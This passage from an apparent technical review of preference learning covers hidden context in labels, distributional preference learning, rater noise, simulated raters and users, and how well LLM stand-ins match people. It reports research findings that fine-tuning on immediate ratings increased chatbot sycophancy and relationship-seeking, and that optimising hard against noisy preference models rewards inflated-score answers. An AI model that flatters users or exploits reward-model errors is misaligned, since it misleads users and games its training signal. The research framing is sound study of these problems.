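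Ranking B first is defensible because B is never anyone's last choice, while A comes last in 40% of contexts. C's influence is harder to defend, since A would have ranked first if the developer had not collected labels on C.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a preference model that can give any score to any answer. If the numbers of comparisons are unequal, the winner can depend on which pairs the developer chose to label more often. For example, A and B get equal scores if the developer compares them twice as often as each other pair, and A ranks first if the developer compares them more often than that.

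Real preference data rarely meet these conditions. Many prompts have only two answers, and Borda count then picks the one the majority prefers. But a network also learns from similar answers to other prompts. If it treats all long answers as alike, for example, labels on thousands of prompts can act like repeated comparisons between a few kinds of answer, and the theorem then roughly describes how the network ranks those kinds.

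Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the 60% in the example all want A to win. If they pretend to like C better than B, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Contractors have little reason to do this, but customers who rate a chatbot they use every day might do it.

### Majorities and strong preferences

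Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a preference model's scores rank answers correctly by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. The ranking can be wrong if the context matters more for some answers than for others.

Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 point because they can't use the information. (The points are invented.) Mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels would favor answers that leave it out, so the trained chatbot would stop mentioning it.

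The scores can be in the wrong order even if every majority favours the answer with the higher average value. The proof uses an example in which answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everybody. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. But B has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C.

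No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everybody, and B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, B is worse on average. The labels split 50–50 in both cases, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one of them.

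Average value isn't obviously the right goal either. Borda count in effect replaces each person's values with ranks, which limits the influence of anyone with extreme preferences. That limit hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Learning a spread instead of a score

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the preference model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and assumes a normal distribution. If raters preferred a to b, the loss is

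$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is the difference between the two means divided by the spread of that difference, so an answer can have a high mean and still lose often if its values vary widely. The other version learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values. This version can fit the A, B, C example exactly, by giving A a high value with 60% probability and a very low one with 40%, and placing B and C in between.

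A would have a wide spread even with unlimited labels, because raters in different contexts value it differently.

The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The combined data don't record which question a rater was answering. This caused little trouble in the original data, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the model could infer the question from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. They tested the models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, each paired with one safe answer and one harmful one.

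| Preference model | Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

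DPL alone did slightly worse than the standard model on jailbreaks. The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their range instead of by the mean. For a prompt requesting a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal because it was more helpful. Its harmfulness also gave it a wider spread, so its low end fell below the refusal's. The best version reduced failures from 47 to 25 of the 187 pairs but lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. These tests measured how the preference models scored existing answers, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

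DPL also estimates the share of variation in value across the whole dataset that the answers themselves account for. In the version with a mean and a spread, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. In the ten-value version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower share for the combined labels reflects the mixture in both versions, but a developer with only the mixed dataset would not know whether 0.53 was low, since the ten-value version gave the same number for the harmlessness labels alone.

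A wide spread can come from two groups with opposite tastes, one group that keeps changing its mind, or raters who followed different instructions, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which. DPL also can't recover average values, because it learns from the same comparisons as any other method.

DPL also treats the values of two answers as independent, although the same context affects both. Suppose there is a polished and a clumsy version of both a long answer and a short one. All raters prefer the polished version when the lengths match, but when the lengths differ, half always choose the long answer and half always choose the short one. To fit the unanimous choices, DPL must give the polished long answer a range of values entirely above the clumsy long one's, and do the same for the short answers. It must then predict either that the polished long answer always beats the clumsy short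 one or that the polished short answer always beats the clumsy long one, but raters split 50–50 on both pairs.

### When a third option should not matter

When extended to more than two options, the Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same regardless of which other options are available.

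Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences about text can't satisfy IIA, because almost any message has others that mean practically the same thing. For instance, if a chatbot guesses people's favourite pets, cat lovers divide their choices between "cat" and "feline", just as the coffee drinkers in the earlier example divided theirs between two similar coffees.

This splitting can reverse what a preference model learns if it assumes IIA. Suppose 70% of raters prefer informative answers and 30% prefer concise ones. If raters compare one answer of each kind, the informative one wins 70% of the time and scores 0.85 higher. If they instead choose the best of four answers, three informative and one concise, the 70% divide their choices among the three informative answers, which get about 23% each, while the concise answer gets 30%. The model then scores the concise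 answer 0.25 higher. The concise answer would score higher whenever more than a quarter of raters chose it, even if 74% preferred informative answers.

Xu and colleagues found such a reversal using answers to prompts like "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers were usually concise, and GPT-4's were usually more informative. When a large majority preferred the GPT-4 answers, a preference model trained on pairs correctly scored them higher. But a model trained on choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. Xu and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, since a policy trained on the second model's scores would move away from what most people want.

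They add that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, where a developer fits a preference model to pairs and then trains a policy on its scores. The risk is greater when developers change one part of that method. Two alternative training algorithms, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, went wrong even on ordinary pairs. But asking raters for more than two answers at a time isn't necessarily harmful. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank whole sets of answers, then split each ranking into pairs. In the example above, 70% of raters would rank all three informative answers above the concise one, so each pair of an informative answer and the concise one would still show the correct 70–30 split.

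### Which effects can reach a pairwise label

Most preference labels compare two answers, which rules out some of the context effects that psychologists have found.

| Influence | Can it affect a choice between two answers? | What would balance it out |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | Yes | Random placement |
| Earlier pairs in the session | Yes | A random order for each rater |
| Mood or tiredness | Yes, if it changes what the rater wants | Spreading each kind of pair over many sessions |
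| Wording of the instructions | Yes | Several wordings, if they really are equivalent |
| Attraction and similarity effects | Not in their usual form, which needs a third option | Varying the other options |
| Compromise effect | No, since it needs an option on each side | Varying the other options |

The answers can still affect each other when there are only two. A plain answer may look lazy beside a detailed one and sensible beside a rambling one. In the notation of DeepHalo, the model by Zhang and colleagues that adds context terms to each option's own value, the score gap between A and B is

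$$v_A - v_B + v_A(B) - v_B(A).$$

A label on this pair reflects the whole sum, so it doesn't show how much comes from the answers' own values and how much from their effects on each other. Comparing A and B with other answers can help. If scores are fixed, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to a third answer must equal the gap from A to that third answer. If the gaps don't add up, context may be affecting the choices. But they also fail to add up when labels are randomly flipped or when raters have different tastes, as in the A, B, C example.

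### What a context-sensitive model needs

A choice model with every possible context term can reproduce any pattern of choices, but it has far too many terms to estimate. Each option needs one term for every combination of the other options, which makes 32 terms for a set of four options and 2,304 for a set of nine, the largest that Ouyang and colleagues used. Many earlier models therefore included only the effects of single options on each other, which leaves out the compromise effect.

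DeepHalo uses the options' features instead of learning a separate term for every combination of options. It converts each option into a list of numbers, averages these lists across all the options shown, and uses the average to adjust each option's list. One step captures how single options affect each other. Each further step adds effects that involve one more option, so two steps are enough for the compromise effect. Researchers can therefore limit how complex the effects are by choosing the number of steps, which is harder in models that mix all the effects together.

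Such a model needs a record of every option the rater saw, and data in which the same or similar options appear in different sets. Suppose the shop with the three coffee makers had always offered all three together, with shares of 60%, 38% and 2%. Three fixed scores would reproduce those shares exactly, and nobody could tell that the third coffee maker had increased another's share without sales data from before it arrived.

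When a pair comes from a larger set, the usual preference record doesn't show what else was in the set. Individual chatbot answers also seldom appear in more than one set, so the model would have to learn how kinds of answers, such as short and long ones, affect each other. To account for position or mood, the developer would also need to record where each answer appeared, who judged it and when, and ideally have the same people judge some pairs again under different conditions.

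### Harm ratings and the choice of raters

Hidden context can also affect labels through the developer's choice of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more and a less consistent half by comparing the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread of that person's ratings in general. The more consistent half rated harm 13.19 points higher on average on the 100-point scale. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

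The details in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or the combined 28 out of about 150. If the total was about 150, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts.

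The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, but the rating scale itself might create this link. Someone who finds most prompts very harmful will give many ratings of 100, and identical ratings look consistent. A hypothetical example can test whether this could happen. Three people agree perfectly about which prompts are worse, and each would repeat their own ratings if asked again. One is strict and adds 30 points to every rating, one is lenient and subtracts 30, and all ratings must stay between 0 and 100. They rate three prompts in each of two serious themes and one mild theme.

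| | Strict | Middling | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in each serious theme | 80, 100, 100 | 50, 70, 90 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Ratings in the mild theme | 40, 60, 80 | 10, 30, 50 | 0, 0, 20 |
| Average rating | 82 | 57 | 29 |
| Average inconsistency ratio | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The strict person looks the most consistent and the lenient one the least, although all of them are fully consistent. A ceiling can therefore produce a negative correlation like the one in PluriHarms. It does so here because most of the themes are serious. With one serious and one mild theme, the floor would make the lenient person look as consistent as the ceiling makes the strict one look.

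The mix of prompts determines how much of the real correlation comes from the ceiling. Ghafouri and colleagues give average ratings for 14 prompts. These range from 6 to 86, and nine are above 50, so this small selection leans only slightly towards serious harm. A better test would repeat the analysis using only prompts that most people rate near the middle, or measure consistency by having people rate the same prompt twice. If the 13-point difference remained, the ceiling could not explain it.

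The filter selects stricter raters, so a preference model trained on their labels would treat more requests as harmful. That is an improvement if these raters judge more carefully. But if they only look consistent because they use the top of the scale, the developer has mistaken a more permissive point of view for noise and removed it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better preference models.

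### What people reward in the moment

PRISM-X measured how fine-tuning on people's immediate reactions changes a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had already trained on preferences, on the PRISM labels. They trained one version on everyone's pooled labels and another that also learned a short code for each participant, so it could adapt to that person. When the participants returned two years later, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the personalised version 5.8 points higher.

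The fine-tuned models wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters compared with 306 for the original model, despite PRISM's 50-word limit, which was partly meant to keep length from influencing the ratings. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant chose it. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised version kept a significant advantage over the original, but most of the effects for the pooled version shrank considerably.

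They also had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and flattery. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences.

| Trait | Change after fine-tuning | Points on the participant's rating for each point of the trait |
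|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that greater specificity was worth roughly 2.2 rating points to participants, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. So people did not prefer the fine-tuned models only for their flattery, and the largest of these gains came from specificity, which most users would want. The regressions behind the right-hand column hold length and the other traits constant, but they only show which traits went with higher ratings. Some other quality that accompanied flattery could explain the higher ratings.

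The participants judged each conversation within minutes of having it. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing money on it, but the label records only the enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues worry about long-term harm from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, though their experiment did not measure it. If their concern is right, the ratings are biased in a consistent direction, and collecting more such ratings would strengthen that bias.

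### Can a richer noise model absorb these effects?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of unreliable answer need different treatment. They accept that existing models could, in principle, be extended to fit any pattern of inconsistency. A Bradley-Terry model can include a separate reliability for each rater, and more elaborate models can add effects for each item. But the annotator who gave one greeting three very different scores revealed nothing about their values, so the developer should discard those ratings. The annotator who changed their score for the neutral reply about Kanye West may have constructed a preference each time, and a clearer question might help. A noise model could assign both annotators a large variance without distinguishing between these cases.

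They also argue that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that tend towards leniency. This argument is weaker than the rest of the reply, because a term for each rater's strictness would be one of the simplest extensions to those models, and the tendency may partly come from the ceiling of the scale.

Richer models work best when the context varies and the developer records it. If the developer knows which answer appeared on the right, the model can learn how much that position helps and subtract the effect. Knowing who the rater is can help too, but in PRISM-X it added only about 1.5 rating points over pooled training, and the personalised model's first replies were just as long as the pooled model's.

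No noise model can identify an influence that affects every label in the same way. Suppose raters prefer long answers partly because they want detail and partly because, when hurried, they take length as a sign of effort. If all the raters were hurried, any split between these two causes fits the data equally well. To separate them, the developer would need other evidence, such as judgements from people who had time to check the answers or had already acted on them.

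## How are simulated raters built, and how are they given human-like noise?

A programmed rater has no hidden context, because a researcher specified everything that can affect its labels. The simplest kind adds up the true reward in each of two clips of behaviour and picks the clip with the higher total. It never makes a mistake, even when the totals differ by a thousandth of a point.

Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they built B-Pref, their benchmark for robot-training algorithms, around a rater with five adjustable faults. It chooses between clips A and B with the formula

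$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_A - R_B)\big), \qquad R_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^A_t,$$

where $r^A_t$ is the true reward at step t of clip A and H is the number of steps in the clip.

The number β sets how reliably the rater picks the higher total, like the reliability number k that Liu and colleagues describe. It is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β. The number γ makes the rater short-sighted by reducing the weight of earlier steps. The last step of the clip has weight 1, the step before it has weight γ, the one before that has weight γ², and so on. With γ at 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip has a weight of about 0.006.

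The other three faults act outside the formula. The rater skips a pair if even the better clip earns less than some threshold, as a person might if neither robot did anything like walking. It calls a tie if the clips' totals differ by less than a second threshold, and each clip then counts as half a win in the training data. Otherwise it chooses by the formula and reverses the choice with probability ε, which represents pressing the wrong button. Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at a tenth of the robot's current average reward over a clip's length, so both rise as the robot improves.

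Suppose a robot can earn up to 1 point per step. In clip A, it walks perfectly for 26 of the 50 steps and then lies on the floor, earning 26 points. In clip B, it shuffles along at half a point per step, earning 25. The error-free rater picks A, but a rater with β at 1 picks A only 73% of the time. A short-sighted rater with γ at 0.9 and no randomness always picks B, because most of the weight falls on the steps that A spends on the floor (the weighted totals are 0.7 for A and 5.0 for B). The last column of the table shows the same comparison when the robot in clip A stays up for 30 steps.

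| Rater | Chance of picking A, totals 26 and 25 | Chance of picking A, totals 30 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice, β = 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Mistakes, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Ties, if the robot averages half a point per step | Tie | 100% |

Random choice matters less as the reward gap between the two options grows, while accidental mistakes are equally common on every pair. The short-sighted rater always gives the same answer to the same pair, so asking it again would never reveal a problem. Its answer here is wrong by the true reward, although plenty of people would also prefer the robot that stays on its feet.

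Lee and colleagues used the values of γ and ε in the table and the β of 1. These are round numbers, not estimates from human data, and the effect of a given β depends on the size of a task's rewards. If every reward in the example were twice as large, the same β would raise the 73% to 88%.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with one rater fault at a time. Both coped fairly well with ties and skipped pairs but often did badly when the rater gave wrong labels, whether by mistake or through random choice. On a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs even gave better results than error-free labels. This may be because the error-free rater picks a winner however close the totals are, and fitting then pushes the two scores apart as if the difference were large.

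Some of these faults don't suit text. Gao and colleagues dropped short-sightedness, skipping and ties, arguing that readers don't usually judge an answer by its last part and that labelling forms don't usually allow ties (MultiPref's did). They kept accidental mistakes and random choice, and introduced a rater that adds a separate, normally distributed error to each answer's score, then picks the answer with the higher total.

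Each kind of noise was increased in small steps until the share of wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 reached the chosen flip rate. For random choice, a flip rate of 25% required a β of 0.8 on summaries and about 1.3 on chatbot answers. Using 0.8 on the chatbot answers would have produced a flip rate of about 32%.

### Prompting and pooling LLM judges

An LLM judge starts as a prompt, which typically contains guidelines on what makes an answer good, a few worked examples, the user's request, the two answers and an instruction to name the better one. The judge must reply in a form that a program can read, and early models were bad at this. *AlpacaFarm* found that ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better and that it depended on personal preference, even though the prompt told it to choose. Its fixes were to make words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely, or to ask for a short explanation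 followed by true or false.

The judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the researchers randomised the order. Randomisation has the same limits here as it does with human raters.

AlpacaFarm (2023) used models that are now long out of date, but few projects have put so much effort into making simulated judges vary as human raters do. It used 13 judges, five built on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the judge saw at once. One GPT-4 prompt told the judge to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. All 13 judges ran at a temperature of 1, which adds some randomness to a model's choice of words, so the same judge could also give different answers on the same pair. Most of the variation came from the choice of model rather than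 the prompts.

The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels by replacing half of all labels with random ones, which are wrong half the time. This also halved the cost, because random labels don't require a language model. Producing 1,000 labels cost $6, compared with $300 for crowd workers.

To compare variability, they measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others on the same pair.

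| Source of labels | Labels that differ from the majority of three others |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 judge, temperature 0 | 10% |
| Pool of 13 judges | 26% |
| Human crowd workers | 35% |
| Pool of 13 judges with 25% flips | 43% |

### How a consistent rater hides a failure

AlpacaFarm trained preference models on labels from humans, from the noisy pool of simulated raters, and from a single GPT-4 judge. It then optimised against each model increasingly hard, either by training further or by picking the best of more answers. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, answer quality rose and then fell, which is overoptimisation, but with labels from the GPT-4 judge it kept rising.

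For example, suppose one answer in 200 is a list padded with invented facts, and only three comparisons in the training data include one. An error-free rater labels all three correctly, and the preference model learns to score padded lists low. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, at least two of the three are wrong 16% of the time, and the model may then score padded lists high. The model will probably score any one rare kind of bad answer correctly, but there are many such kinds, and a few will end up with scores that are far too high.

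If the developer picks the best of 16 answers, the 16 include a padded list only 8% of the time. A set of 1,024 answers includes at least one 99% of the time, and a padded list is then picked because its score is inflated. A researcher who had tested the method with the error-free rater would have seen quality improve all the way to 1,024 and recommended that number. With human labels, following that recommendation could give users a padded list almost every time.

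AlpacaFarm found a milder version of this. With the single GPT-4 judge, picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning did better, beating a reference model 55% of the time, compared with 51% for the best of 1,024.

The flips were mainly responsible for the overoptimisation. The pool of 13 judges showed none without flips, while a single GPT-4 judge with flips seemed to show it. The researchers chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced the decline, after 0% and 17.5% had failed to, so the match with human data is partly a result of that choice. AlpacaFarm shows that using a rater without this noise can lead to the wrong conclusion about how far to optimise, but it doesn't independently predict where the decline begins.

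Developers who want a good model rather than a realistic experiment have no reason to add errors to the labels. Constitutional AI, for example, uses its judge's labels without flipping any.

### Role-play, personas and real opening messages

A simulated user has to write messages, and may also judge them. Suh and colleagues compared several designs built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest and most common is a role-play prompt, which instructs the model to act as a human user with a certain goal and includes advice such as not being too detailed. Another language model produced the goals by summarising real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection.

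This design needs no human messages, but it starts from a model trained to be a helpful assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that such a model tends to write cooperative, well-organised messages, whereas people leave things out, phrase requests confusingly and add details later. Their role-play prompts explicitly asked for short messages, information spread over several turns and the occasional typo. A prompt like that lists human habits but leaves the frequency of each one up to the model.

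Suh and colleagues' second design takes the opening message from a real WildChat user, so it is as vague or clumsy as real openings are, but the role-playing model still writes every later message.

Another design adds a persona, a short description drawn at random for each conversation. One describes an impatient user who expects fast, to-the-point answers. Personas imitate disagreement between people by making simulated users differ from one another, but they do little to reproduce the inconsistency of a single person. A simulated user with the impatient persona is impatient from the first message, instead of becoming impatient after a few unhelpful replies as a real user often does.

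The last design fine-tunes the model on messages that WildChat users wrote, so the habits and their frequencies come from data. The data also limit the design, because the conversations that Suh and colleagues used date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People may write differently to newer systems, so they trained a second simulated user on later conversations with other models and reserved it for testing.

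### What UserLM, HumanLM and DITTO optimise

Naous and colleagues built UserLM, a simulated user, by fine-tuning a language model on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each conversation, then split the conversation into one training example per user message. The model learns to predict each message from the summary and the conversation up to that point. A final example trains it to produce a special marker where the real user stopped writing, because people usually leave a conversation without saying so.

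Without a summary, researchers can't steer the simulated user towards a task, but if the summary contains everything the user said, the model just repeats it. Naous and colleagues settled on a summary that gives a general goal with no specifics, so the model's output determines what is revealed and when.

UserLM's training maximises the probability of the real messages. The usual measure of success is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the real text a higher probability. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely next words or word pieces. Starting from a model already trained as an assistant gave worse perplexity than starting from one trained only on general text. Of two assistant models, the larger gave the worse result, with a perplexity of 27 compared with 18 for the smaller.

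UserLM's behaviour varies without added noise. In simulated maths and coding tasks, it made demands that were not in its instructions, such as asking for a function with a particular name, in 44% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 1% of cases when playing the user. The test shows that UserLM varies more than GPT-4o, but it had no human figure, so it doesn't show whether UserLM varies as much as real users do.

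In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) object to training models to copy a user's wording. Someone who dislikes a policy might write "bad idea" one day and a sarcastic "well, what a promising start" the next. A model that learns to imitate the user's emojis can miss the sarcasm. HumanLM therefore learns to match six things behind a message: the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. The researchers call descriptions of these, such as "empathy for the victims", latent states.

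Given a news story and a profile of a user, the model describes one of the six, and an LLM judge scores the description from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the user's actual comment. The judge scores several attempts side by side, because it tends to give vague and precise descriptions the same score when it scores them separately. Training makes the better attempts more likely. The model also writes full replies, which the judge scores as a whole. Wu and colleagues say that a single score for the whole reply would not be enough. If the real comment was sympathetic, opposed to the policy and sarcastic, three replies that each get one of these right could receive the same score, and the model would not learn which part to fix.

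Nobody asked the users what they felt, so the judge can only infer these states from the text. HumanLM therefore learns to match a language model's interpretation of the user.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DITTO, which adds written criticism to training. The model writes a draft, and an LLM judge scores it and explains what was wrong. The model then writes a second version after seeing the criticism. Training compares the scores of all drafts and second versions and makes the better ones more likely in response to the original prompt, so the finished model should write something like the improved version on the first try. A further update trains the model to make better use of criticism.

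DITTO's training covers ten tasks, and not all of them reward human-like behavior. In one, two characters haggle over a price. The judge marked a seller down for repetitive, lecture-like phrasing, which is a fair complaint about realism. It also marked the seller down for failing to close the deal, though real people often fail to do so. Training on that score improves the model's negotiating but may make it less realistic.

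| Simulated user | What it learns from | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt, with or without a persona | Instructions only | Nothing further |
| UserLM | Real messages to ChatGPT | Probability of the real next message |
| HumanLM | Real comments, reviews, emails and chats | An LLM judge's scores for matching latent states and whole replies |
| DITTO | Ten tasks, from role play to maths errors | Task scores for drafts and revised versions |

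These objectives have different effects on variation. Suppose a user who gets a certain unhelpful answer would complain 70% of the time and give up 30% of the time. UserLM's loss is lowest if the model also complains 70% of the time. But if a model is rewarded for matching the one recorded reaction, its best policy is to complain every time, which matches 70% of the time. Complaining at the human rate matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). HumanLM and the DITTO tasks with a single correct answer use this kind of reward. Unless something else in training preserves variety, a model trained this way could get each user's typical reaction right and still be too consistent, like AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 judge.

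A realistic simulated user doesn't necessarily produce realistic labels. In Suh and colleagues' set-up, separate LLM judges score the conversation, so any confusion or forgetfulness in the simulated user affects the reward only through what it writes.

### The same error rate from different causes

Suppose human raters get 10% of labels wrong in the first half of a shift and 40% in the second half because they are tired. (These numbers are invented, and the evidence on tiredness is weak.) A programmed rater that flips 25% of labels at random has the same overall error rate, but a developer couldn't use it to test whether shorter shifts would help. Halving the shift would cut the human error rate to 10%, while the programmed rater would still flip 25%.

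A framing effect is even harder to reproduce by flipping labels. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A over answer B when asked which is more helpful, but only 40% choose A when asked which they would keep. A simulation that is based on the first wording and flips 25% of its labels gives A 55% of the labels under either wording. No flip rate below 50% can turn its majority for A into the majority for B that the second wording produces.

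Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise mattered little once the overall rate was the same, but the three types they tested limit what we can conclude from this. Under all three, the better answer still wins most of the time on every pair, so more labels would correct the errors. None of the three depends on wording, order or time of day.

AlpacaFarm's figures are weak evidence that human noise contains something that random flips lack. If errors are independent, randomly flipping 17.5% of the labels from the pool of 13 simulated judges would make a label differ from the majority of three others about 39% of the time. The rate for crowd workers was lower, at 35%, but their labels led to overoptimisation, while the simulation with 17.5% flips showed none. This is only one comparison, and it assumes that the researchers ran the 17.5% test with the whole pool. Still, we would expect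 this result if people share some of their mistakes, because shared mistakes can mislead a preference model without making raters disagree.

LLM judges have context effects, but not necessarily the same ones as humans. AlpacaFarm's judges favoured the first answer, while PRISM-X's participants slightly favoured the last of four. Researchers could tell a judge in its prompt that it is tired, but its labels would then reflect how people write about tiredness, which may differ from how tired people rate.

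B-Pref's short-sighted rater is closer to human-like noise because its errors occur where short-sightedness would cause them, on clips that end differently from how they began. Researchers could model other causes of error in the same way. For tiredness, they could raise the error rate ε with every pair rated since the last break. For position bias, they could add a small bonus to the score of whichever answer is on the right. They would need measurements from people to set the size of these effects. PRISM-X provides one for position, but there is no comparable figure for tiredness among people who label chatbot answers.

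One of DITTO's tasks simulates mistakes from their causes. The model reads a school maths problem and a description of a misconception, and must pick the wrong answer that a student with that misconception would choose. This works because the training data link individual wrong answers to the misconceptions behind them, whereas preference records usually don't link a choice to its cause.

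## How closely do simulated raters match the people they stand in for?

A simulated rater can agree with people as a group, for example about which of four chatbots is the most popular, and still predict each person's choices poorly. PRISM-X measured both kinds of match. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, to simulate each of their 530 returning participants.

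The participants came from 52 countries and each completed four trials, which covered a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In every trial they spoke with four chatbots: an ordinary Llama model, the pooled and personalised fine-tuned versions, and a Llama model whose prompt described the participant. They ranked all four at the end without knowing which was which.

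The stand-in's prompt included the participant's demographic details, their statement of how AI systems should behave and their description of their own values. In one condition, the stand-in read and ranked the participant's four conversations. In the other, it was given only the topic, held its own conversations with the four chatbots and ranked those.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

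Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four chatbots make six pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}.$$

Suppose Ana ranks the chatbots W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst.

| Stand-in's ranking | Same order | Opposite order | Tau | Same first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 6 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| X, W, Z, Y | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | No |
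| W, Z, Y, X | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Z, Y, X, W | 0 | 6 | −1 | No |

A simulated rater can order most pairs correctly but miss Ana's favourite, or pick her favourite but rank the rest in reverse order. Kirk and colleagues therefore reported first choices as well as tau, using 1,855 trials in which no chatbot produced an error.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Same first choice |
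|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Stand-in that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Stand-in that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own 0–100 ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means the stand-in put about 61% of pairs in the person's order, compared with 50% for guessing. On first choices, the stand-ins that read the person's conversations closed about a third of the gap between guessing and the person's own consistency, while those that held their own conversations closed about a sixth.

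The 68.8% figure comes from comparing two answers from the same trial, so it doesn't measure how often people repeat a choice on another day. People's choices also change between days, so the best a stand-in could do from a profile is probably below 68.8%, which would make the true shortfall smaller than the table suggests.

### A high correlation from four points

As a group, the simulated raters appeared to match people very closely. Kirk and colleagues estimated a popularity score for each chatbot from the human rankings and another from the simulated ones, using a Bradley-Terry model extended to whole rankings. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 for simulated raters that read conversations and 0.98 for those that held their own conversations.

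Each correlation rests on only four points, one per chatbot, and the chatbots fell into two groups. Among people, the odds of coming first, relative to the ordinary Llama model, were 1.7 times as high for the personalised version, 1.6 times for the pooled version and 0.8 times for the prompted version. A rater that could only tell the two fine-tuned chatbots (personalised and pooled) from the other two might score the fine-tuned pair 1 and the others 0. Those scores would correlate with the human odds at about 0.98.

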